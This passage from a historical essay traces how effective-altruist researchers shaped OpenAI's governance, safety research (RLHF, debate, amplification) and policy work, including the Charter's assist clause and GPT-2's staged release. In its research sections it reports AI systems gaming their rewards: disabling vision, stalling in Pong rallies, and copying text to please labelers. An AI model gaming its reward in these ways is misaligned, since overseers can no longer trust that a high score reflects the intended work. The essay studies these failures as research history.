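Karnofsky defended the grant when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about it. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company might have taken its place. He said much of the grant was about taking part in OpenAI's early decisions, but he didn't name one that he had changed. The published transcript is garbled where he gives his overall verdict, but he seems to have meant that it was one of Open Philanthropy's better grants.

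Another supporter said that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would justify making the AI race 0.001% faster, but admitted that the real acceleration was probably much greater. A sceptic thought that even a 0.1% acceleration might outweigh the benefit, but said a decent counterargument could reverse that view. Nobody had measured either effect. The supporter also argued that the effective altruists who worked at OpenAI had far more influence, good and bad, than the money did, and that most of them would have worked there without the grant.

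Four safety and policy hires with documented ties to effective altruism started after the announcement. Three of them came through FHI or the movement's own channels, but no public account of how they were hired mentions the grant. The legitimacy view is plausible for newcomers, but no identified employee's case supports it.

### Leaving the board

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped start Anthropic. He may have faced a harder conflict before leaving. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a press report that the researchers who founded Anthropic first asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out, and left when they failed. The report cited three people familiar with the attempt and dated it to 2021. Tax filings list Karnofsky as a director in 2020 and 2021, so he was probably on the board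 at the time. The quoted passage doesn't describe what he did, but his wife and brother-in-law were among the people leaving, so he would have had good reason to stay out of it.

Karnofsky could hardly have stayed on OpenAI's board while his wife ran a competitor, though some critics who think $30 million was a fair price for the seat blame the network for not trying to keep it. The published terms gave the seat to him personally and didn't mention a right to choose his successor. In the Patel interview he described it as a seat "for a few years", which suggests that Open Philanthropy never expected to keep it indefinitely.

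The network was also still represented on the board after Karnofsky left. Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, became a director in 2021. People have speculated that Karnofsky recommended her, but neither appears to have confirmed it. She was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. The next day, a participant in one of the online discussions still thought the original grant looked like a good bet, but worried that Altman would return and remove the directors who cared most about safety. Altman did return, and when Toner (2023) announced her resignation on 30 November, she wrote that the board had acted because of doubts about its ability to supervise the company and had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work.

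## Whether the cohort set OpenAI's technical safety research

The network's influence on OpenAI's safety research is easier to trace than Karnofsky's influence as a director, because research papers list their authors, sources and acknowledgements. One line of work runs through six papers released between June 2016 and September 2020. It began with a list of ways AI systems could cause accidents and led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method OpenAI later used to turn its language models into ChatGPT.

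Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote all six papers, and both had documented ties to the network, so the cohort was clearly involved. It is harder to tell whether they brought the ideas with them, and whether OpenAI would have studied something else if it had hired other people.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei was still at Google when the first of these papers appeared. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five research problems about accidents, meaning harm that the designers of an AI system did not intend. They illustrated each one with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

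- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: a robot whose reward depends on seeing no mess switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try new ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
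- Distributional shift: a robot that learned its job in offices goes to work in a factory, where its habits are dangerous.

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer gives the system the wrong goal. Scalable oversight matters when the designer can recognise good behaviour but cannot practically check it often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the goal is right, because the system is still learning or has learned from the wrong examples.

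"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" departed somewhat from the network's usual arguments. It said that researchers could study accidents without discussing superintelligence, and that discussing extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". It listed FHI and MIRI among groups doing related work, but noted that neither had focused much on modern machine learning.

Their acknowledgements named a mixed group of people. They thanked Holden Karnofsky and Toby Ord for discussions, and also Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. He did a small part of his work on the paper at OpenAI, so his connection with the company began at least nine months before Open Philanthropy described him as a researcher there.

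Other laboratories soon began working on the problems in the list. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of them into simple test environments and credited Amodei's group for the one on side effects. Two standard learning algorithms collected the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

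RLHF grew mainly out of the oversight problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what the AI does. This works for a video game with points. Nobody knows how to write a good rule for scrambling an egg, but most people can tell a well-scrambled egg from a bad one.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what people would like. Their system ran three processes at the same time:

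1. The AI acts in a game or simulation and learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A program selects pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit the person's choices, and the AI trains on the new scores.

The second and third steps need a way of turning choices into scores. If the reward model gives clip A a total score of r_A and clip B a total of r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is:

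P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. Then r_B − r_A is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73.

During training, the penalty on the reward model is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person picks B, it is 1.31, and training changes the scores more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability of A from 0.73 to about 0.71. The formula for converting scores into probabilities dates from 1952, and chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win a game.

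The method needed little human work. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an AI trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the AI learned a lot on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the AI did, and usually took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers estimated that each Atari game cost about $36 in human labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing.

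They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons. No reward function for backflips existed, so this was closer to the method's purpose than matching known game scores.

One failure resembled the reward hacking on the previous year's list. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the AI playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It repeated the same moves in extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the researchers were not adding new comparisons that could have corrected it.

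### From games to language

Two years later the team applied the method to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version with 774 million parameters to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, using people's choices of the best of four continuations. After 5,000 choices for each style, people preferred the trained model's writing to the original's 86% to 88% of the time.

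A language model that chases a reward can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

adjusted reward = score − β × log(p_new / p_old)

p_new is the probability that the model being trained would write a given text, p_old is the probability that the original model would, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For summaries of news articles, β was 0.1. If training made a summary 20 times more likely, the penalty would be 0.1 × log(20), or about 0.3, and a score of 1.2 would count as 0.9. The penalty also keeps the model writing the kind of text that the reward model was trained to score. Without it, a model rewarded for happy writing produced strings of repeated words such as "easily".

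Summarization went less well. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences. People preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of a post to the model's summary. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The model had learned to produce summaries that the labelers rewarded, which weren't the kind the researchers wanted.

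A programming error during the project gave the method a bad goal by reversing the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The model kept writing fluently but was trained to get the worst possible ratings. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed much of the labeling problem. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and told them how they were doing. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

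People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained using 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to the human ones about 65% of the time. The models also summarized news articles well without any training on them.

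But the team also found that too much training against the reward model made the summaries worse. A little training improved them, but with much more, people liked them less and less while the predicted scores stayed high. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people disliked. A stronger penalty for the model drifting from its starting point delays this decline but also makes the improvement smaller.

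### Judging work that people cannot check

RLHF depends on people being able to tell which of two outputs is better. A reader can compare two summaries of a Reddit post, but might not be able to tell which of two thousand-page proofs contains a mistake. In 2018 the safety team proposed debate and amplification as ways to train AI to do work that people cannot check.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested having two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for someone's holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but can follow the argument once a debater raises it. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

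A short debate can settle a question that would take the judge a long time to answer alone, such as how many primes there are below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 170, when there are 168. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. For the two counts to add up to 170, at least one must be false, and Bob picks that half. They split that half the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

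Irving and colleagues used the same reasoning to prove that, with perfect players, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Human judges make mistakes, but the proof treats the judge as a computer program that never does.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes a test of debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. An honest player argued for the correct digit, a liar argued for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. In the main version, the liar had to name a digit at the start, and the honest player won only if it beat all nine possible lies.

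| How the judge saw the digit | Correct with 4 pixels | Correct with 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate in which the liar could change the false answer | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate in which the liar had to commit to one | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Debate made the judge much more accurate, and a lot of the gain came from forcing the liar to commit to an answer. The experiment is still very different from an argument about economics or a proof. The players could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake one, while a debater using words can say anything. Honesty usually won, but the researchers had assigned one player to be honest, and an AI would have to learn that strategy. In an informal version, a few people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found it extremely difficult to lie successfully.

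The second proposal breaks hard questions into easier ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called it iterated amplification. Someone comparing two designs for a city's transit system might ask several copies of an AI about construction costs, likely passenger numbers and possible risks, and then combine the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer by itself. The person can use the improved AI on a harder question, and the process repeats. At each stage, the person and several copies together should do a little better than one copy, so the AI always has something better to imitate.

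Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on five puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. For each puzzle, amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to break a question down, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The comparison slightly overstates amplification's advantage, because a program written to divide the puzzles stood in for the human. They acknowledged that the experiments did not test whether people could do the same with real problems.

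In amplification, the person has to think of useful questions, whereas in debate an opponent has a reason to find the weak point, so debate could work even when the judge doesn't know what to ask. But the opponent also has a reason to mislead. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and admitted that training AI to be convincing sounds dangerous.

Irving later continued working on debate at Google DeepMind. The original theory could require an honest debater to do an impossibly large amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed this by designing debates in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a liar with far more computing power.

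### Where the ideas came from

| Paper | Subject | Authors with documented ties | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | Five accident problems | Amodei, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt | Chris Olah, John Schulman, Dan Mané |
| Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | Learning from comparisons | Christiano, Amodei | Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg |
| Irving and colleagues, May 2018 | Debate | Christiano, Amodei | Geoffrey Irving |
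| Christiano and colleagues, October 2018 | Amplification | Christiano, Amodei | Buck Shlegeris |
| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | RLHF for language | Daniel Ziegler, Amodei, Christiano | Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Tom Brown, Alec Radford, Geoffrey Irving |
| Stiennon and colleagues, September 2020 | RLHF for summaries | Ziegler, Amodei, Christiano | Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss, Alec Radford |

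Some people in the last column may have had ties that never became public. Even so, people with documented ties were a minority of authors on both language papers, and Christiano led the team that wrote the second.

The best evidence that the cohort brought ideas to OpenAI is a footnote in a paper by Amodei and colleagues. They wrote that part of their section on scalable oversight "draws heavily" on an informal essay from *AI Control*, a blog Christiano was writing in 2015. They also credited informal writing by Christiano and a coauthor with inspiring other parts of the paper.

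The section that drew on Christiano's essay describes an AI that sees its true reward only occasionally. It proposes training a model to predict the missing rewards, letting the AI ask for the information it would learn most from, and testing all this on Atari games. The 2017 experiments did all three. The reward model predicted what people would like, the program chose clips on which several versions of that model made different predictions, and seven of the tasks were Atari games. The main change was that people compared clips instead of giving the AI an occasional true reward.

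The comparison method came from earlier work outside OpenAI. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as work by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, and that their feedback method closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and others. At least a dozen earlier papers had trained AI on human ratings or rankings. Those systems handled much simpler tasks, often using features that a programmer had chosen by hand. Christiano and colleagues' advance in 2017 was to make the approach work with large neural networks using a practical amount of human feedback.

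Three of the 2017 paper's six authors, Leike, Martic and Legg, worked at DeepMind. The paper doesn't divide up the credit, so it would be wrong to credit RLHF mainly to OpenAI's cohort. DeepMind also continued the work. Irving joined Leike, Legg and others on a 2018 paper that combined comparisons with human demonstrations in Atari games. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Legg and four others proposed a research programme of their own based on learned rewards.

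The other problems on the 2016 list also came from several places. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, who worked with FHI, had written about AI designed to have a small impact, an early version of the side-effects problem. But safe exploration already had a large academic literature, and much of the work on distributional shift came from statistics and economics.

Amplification is the best candidate for an idea that originated with the cohort. Technically, it most closely resembled the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which also improves by imitating a stronger, slower version of itself. AlphaZero can check its progress by seeing who wins, but Christiano's method is for questions where nobody can look up the right answer, so it relies on human judgement about how to combine the answers to smaller questions.

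Debate shows how an idea could spread from the cohort to a colleague. Irving and his co-authors wrote that they found debate "while trying to better understand amplification", and they thanked participants at a January 2018 retreat run by FHI for useful discussions. The network helped with debate, but Irving, the paper's first author, had no documented tie to it.

### What OpenAI would have studied otherwise

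OpenAI would probably have done some safety research without the cohort. Its founders had promised to take safety seriously, and Schulman already worked there when he co-wrote the list of five problems. A team of machine-learning researchers with no ties to the network might have preferred to work on safe exploration or distributional shift, since both had established methods and many earlier papers to build on.

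RLHF would probably have reached language models anyway. Ziegler and colleagues cited a group led by Florian Böhm that was independently training a summarization model on human ratings at the time. Natasha Jaques and others had already used people's reactions to train dialogue models, and OpenAI adopted their method of penalizing a model for drifting from its original behavior. Another group had trained dialogue models on rewards learned from people.

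The independent projects were smaller. Böhm's group used 2,500 human ratings, while OpenAI collected tens of thousands of comparisons and had larger language models. Still, several groups were training language models on human judgements in 2019, so OpenAI would probably not have ignored the idea for long. It had Radford's models and Schulman's widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, which both language papers relied on. Without the cohort, the work might plausibly have come a year or two later, though nobody can measure the delay.

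This estimate may be too low if the 2017 paper inspired some of the later groups, because the cohort would then deserve part of the credit for the work that supposedly would have replaced its own. But Akrour and Wilson had published years earlier, and DeepMind had the people and the interest to scale up their ideas. The shared-worry view explains RLHF fairly well, because people outside OpenAI's cohort already had most of what it required.

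Without the cohort, OpenAI would have been much less likely to study amplification or debate. In 2018 neither could improve a product, and both dealt with AI more capable than any that existed. A company would have had little reason to fund them unless some of its researchers expected such systems and had thought about how to supervise them. Christiano had been thinking about supervising such systems before he joined, which fits the influence view.

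### Did RLHF help safety or sales?

A language model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because text on the internet often continues that way. Training it on human preferences makes it more likely to give a useful answer. This training is a modest form of alignment, and a company also needs it to sell a chatbot.

In *Gods and Demons*, Karen Hao counts RLHF among the safety projects that helped OpenAI commercially. She writes that many of the people most worried about AI felt that Altman was co-opting their work for a purpose opposed to their values. The harshest version of this charge is that RLHF did little about the dangers that motivated it and mainly made AI usable enough for millions of customers, which brought in money to build more powerful systems.

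The researchers foresaw the commercial uses. Ziegler and colleagues thought the work mattered for both capabilities and safety, and singled out dialogue as a task that needed human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues listed dialogue, translation and question answering as possible applications. They also warned that people could use the method to make models more manipulative, and that it could contribute to job losses. A chatbot was an obvious next step, though the researchers may have disliked what OpenAI did later.

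Christiano defended the work against this criticism in a January 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, about two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' income, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He thought that as RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody else would have developed it. He saw the research's main benefit as preparation, since it is hard to make progress on the difficult alignment problems before trying the basic solutions.

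His claim about imitation is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results, in which a small model trained on feedback beat an imitator ten times its size. Using a much smaller model saves a company a lot of money. But Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human summaries for the imitator to learn from. Collecting their feedback data took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and training the larger model against it used about 320 GPU-days, or one graphics processor running for most of a year. Imitation might have done much better with the same budget, so the experiment can't settle whether his claim is right.

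Independent work in 2019 provides good support for Christiano's argument that others would have developed RLHF, but the argument also reduces the credit he can claim. If RLHF was coming anyway, the cohort's work on it did little to speed up commercial AI or make it safer.

The papers show that Christiano didn't invent the argument about preparation after the fact. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues described human feedback on language as a step towards debate and amplification, since both need AI that can communicate with people. A year later Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks whose results people can't easily evaluate. The plan was sincere, but its value depends on whether the later steps work. RLHF by itself doesn't solve the problem seen in the copied summaries, where a model learns whatever its judges happen to reward.

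RLHF is now a standard way to train chatbots, but when Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he said alignment "remains a difficult technical problem", according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*. Researchers still study debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds new theory, while *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raise doubts about its foundations.

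## Whether the cohort set OpenAI's policy work

Much of OpenAI's policy work between 2017 and 2020 started from a worry that companies or countries competing to build AGI might skimp on safety for fear that a less careful rival would get there first. This could reflect the network's influence, since researchers at FHI were writing about the problem before OpenAI existed. But the worry could also have come from reading about the nuclear arms race, and Sam Altman was already comparing AI to the Manhattan Project in 2015.

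### The plan to raise money from governments

In the autumn of 2017 Page Hedley, the policy adviser whom Dario Amodei had hired, gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on preventing a race. According to a Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima, he proposed that OpenAI first coordinate other AI companies, then connect them with the US government, and eventually help create an international regime for advanced AI. Hedley told the New Yorker that the companies might form a coalition and work with an international body like NATO. As Hedley remembered it, Greg Brockman didn't understand how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking how it would raise money.

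Elon Musk was threatening to stop funding OpenAI, which needed money badly and had already tried to get some by appealing to fear of a race. The New Yorker reported that in the summer of 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. An official who looked into the claim found no evidence of such a project. Altman says he doesn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

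Brockman responded to the presentation by proposing to raise money from governments, an idea that staff came to call the "countries plan". Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the plan in a Lawfare interview about the New Yorker's investigation. The same year, Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book, wrote about it in The Atlantic, and 龙 summarised Roose's article in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

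| | Wall Street Journal, March | The New Yorker, April | The Atlantic, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who devised it | Brockman | Brockman | Brockman and Ilya Sutskever |
| Who would pay | The nuclear powers on the UN Security Council | Rival powers including China and Russia, perhaps in a bidding war | The US and other major governments, in an auction |
| How it ended | Not explained | OpenAI dropped it after several employees talked about quitting | OpenAI shelved it when Microsoft came in |

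The disagreement about the buyers matters because a bidding war would set the nuclear powers against each other, while in the Journal's version Brockman wanted to sell to all of them so as not to destabilise the world order. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, remembered Brockman's aim as creating a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off. Every government would have to pay, because refusing would be dangerous if its rivals had paid.

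According to 龙's summary, Brockman and Sutskever thought selling AGI to governments was acceptable because they expected governments to take it from private companies sooner or later, given its importance to national security. They reasoned that OpenAI might as well sell it to them now and use the money to build it.

Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia or China was close to treason, and he considered quitting. In December 2017 he emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to say the plan would intensify an arms race, could lead to atrocities and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

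OpenAI denies that it ever considered selling AGI to any country. It told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration, and told the New Yorker that people had discussed something like an International Space Station for AI. Brockman says he never seriously entertained an auction. A second Chinese summary of Roose's article, 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), says the plan began as a consortium of countries that would develop AGI together and share the benefits, and only later turned into countries competing to pay for priority access. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) also describes the deal as one for access to future AGI. If the plan did change this way, both sides could believe their own account, since someone who remembered the consortium could honestly say that nobody had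 proposed selling AGI.

Amodei's email is the best evidence that the plan went further than cooperation, because he wrote it at the time and a shared research project is unlikely to have prompted it. The later recollections need more caution, since Amodei and Clark now run a competitor and Hedley has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Still, Roose's account of the plan comes from five people, and a junior researcher told the New Yorker about hearing the plan at a company meeting.

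The New Yorker's explanation of how the plan ended fits the dates better than The Atlantic's. Microsoft invested in July 2019, about a year and a half after Amodei's email, but by January 2018 Altman was already pitching a different idea, a cryptocurrency that people could redeem for the AGI's attention. He described it at a Los Angeles hotel to a gathering that included Nick Bostrom and at least seven billionaires. Amodei wrote in his notes that the idea was absurd, and wondered whether Vladimir Putin would end up owning some of the currency.

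The network's role was mostly to object to the proposal. Amodei had ties to the network, and his threat to leave probably carried weight, since Hedley thought that losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war. But nobody has named the other employees who talked about quitting, and they could have objected to auctioning a potentially catastrophic technology to nuclear powers without being effective altruists. The original proposal came from someone with no established tie to the network at the time, and OpenAI didn't adopt it.

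### The report on malicious uses

The network's role is much clearer in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 others. The paper grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, a year before Brundage moved to OpenAI. He was then at FHI, and Avin was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Their co-authors included Clark and Amodei from OpenAI, and Helen Toner, then at Open Philanthropy.

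"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" looked about five years ahead, at crime, terrorism and propaganda rather than superintelligence. It argued that AI would make existing attacks easier to carry out, make new ones possible and change what a typical attack looked like. In phishing, for example, a criminal can send the same crude email to a million people, or spend a day researching one victim and write a message that person is likely to believe. Few victims are worth a day's work, but if AI does the research and writing, the criminal can send personal messages to a million people, including those who weren't worth the effort before.

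In one fictional scenario from "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", an attacker hides a bomb in an ordinary cleaning robot. The robot joins the others at a finance ministry and cleans normally until it recognises the minister's face, then detonates the bomb.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider misuse when choosing what to work on and publish. It suggested that AI researchers copy some habits from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before making it public. It also suggested that the field explore assessing risks before publication and sharing some work with only a few trusted organisations.

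*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is the strongest example of a policy idea reaching OpenAI through the network. People at two existential-risk institutes led the project, and OpenAI helped write and promote the report. OpenAI then hired its first author and, a year after the report came out, tried several of its ideas on GPT-2.

Even so, most of the paper's content came from outside the network. Its methods came largely from computer security, and its authors included people from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and a security company. Clark, who had no known ties to the network when he joined OpenAI, was the third author. FHI and its Cambridge counterpart contributed by bringing these people together and asking what AI would let attackers do, when few AI researchers were asking that question.

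### The Charter and its assist clause

In its Charter, published on 9 April 2018, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, do the research needed to make AGI safe, stay at the forefront of AI capabilities, and cooperate with other institutions. It also said it expected to publish less of its research in future because of safety and security concerns.

The unusual part was the assist clause, under which OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. If Google met these conditions, OpenAI could in principle have to give up its own attempt and offer Google its staff and computers.

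Amodei has said that he began drafting the Charter in early 2018 and spent weeks arguing for the clause with Altman and Brockman. To Vima reports that he was annoyed when Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast, since Brockman had contributed less to it. Both accounts probably come from Amodei, who had reason to emphasise his own part. OpenAI's announcement acknowledged feedback from many unnamed people inside and outside the organisation, but no one else seems to have claimed credit for the clause.

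OpenAI's policy work closely resembles what researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had been recommending. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has a skill level, c, and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because care slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which is safe with probability equal to that team's s.

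Suppose one team has a skill of 0.8 and chooses a care level of 0.5, for a score of 0.3. A weaker team with a skill of 0.6 can win by choosing a care level of only 0.2, for a score of 0.4, but there is then an 80% chance of disaster. If the stronger team expects this, it will be less careful too.

In the model, danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much each team would hate for another to win. A team that doesn't mind losing to a careful rival has no reason to take risks to stay ahead. The assist clause would reduce both sources of danger, because OpenAI would leave the race near the end and had announced in advance that it could accept another team's victory.

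Bostrom had made a similar case for collaboration in *Superintelligence*, which Altman had read, so Altman could have picked up the idea without Amodei. But the Charter's assist clause, which promises to help whoever is ahead, doesn't follow naturally from Altman's wish in 2015 to beat Google. Most of the Charter, including its concern for all humanity, fits OpenAI's founding announcement well. The assist clause departs from that announcement, and there is good evidence that someone from the network was behind the clause.

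It is harder to say whether the clause could ever have worked. OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and had acceptable values, when its own staff would have a strong incentive to conclude that the rival fell short. Other laboratories hadn't made the same promise, so if OpenAI was ahead, a competitor could still race to catch up.

### What happened to the clause in the Microsoft deal

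Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was the first serious test of the promise. Amodei had helped pitch the deal to Bill Gates, but many people on his safety team were anxious about what Microsoft would ask for. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with the assist clause at the top. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi picked out this list as an important detail in how and why Amodei left.

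The dispute was about mergers. If OpenAI ever assisted another laboratory, it would most likely do so by letting that laboratory take it over, so Amodei wanted a guarantee that Microsoft couldn't block such a takeover. According to the New Yorker, Altman agreed to protect the clause, but in June, as the Microsoft deal was closing, Amodei found that the contract let Microsoft block mergers. Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and then had a colleague confirm it. Amodei later said, "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

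Roose's version is slightly different. According to 龙, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused the guarantee, and Amodei believed that Altman had either given in to get the deal done or never asked. 量子位 says that Altman first agreed to handle the matter, then left Amodei with the false impression that he had discussed it with Microsoft. Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute.

The two versions rely on the same main witness, and both can be true, since Altman could have denied that the provision existed and later blamed Microsoft for it. The contract would show what Microsoft was entitled to block, but not what Altman had said about it. If Amodei is right about the provision, OpenAI maintained the promise publicly while giving an investor the power to prevent it from fulfilling the promise.

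The legitimacy view would predict this. The clause required no sacrifice in April 2018, when AGI seemed far away, and it impressed people who worried about a race to build it. It became a liability as soon as an investor wanted some assurance that OpenAI wouldn't give itself away. People familiar with OpenAI's governing documents told the New Yorker that the Charter has since been so diluted that it means nothing.

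Holden Karnofsky's objections also failed to stop OpenAI from becoming a capped-profit company. According to the New Yorker, he told his fellow directors that the plan greatly undervalued the nonprofit and that he couldn't support it in good faith. His vote is recorded as a no in notes from the time but as an abstention in the minutes, apparently without his consent and because a lawyer for the board had warned that a dissent might invite an investigation. OpenAI says that several employees remember him abstaining.

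### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version of it. Laboratories normally published their models so that others could check and build on the work. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or produce spam and phishing messages in bulk. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

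OpenAI released the larger versions over the next nine months. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them generally write better.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion, the full model |

Many AI researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, a director of research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while making it harder for other scientists to reproduce its results. Some critics noticed that journalists had seen GPT-2 before most researchers could, and suspected a publicity stunt. Hugh Zhang, writing in The Gradient, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. People learned to distrust photographs because they knew how easily anyone could alter them, and he argued that wide access to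 text generators would teach them the same caution about writing.

Withholding the model also couldn't work for long. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The next month Salesforce published a language model slightly larger than GPT-2.

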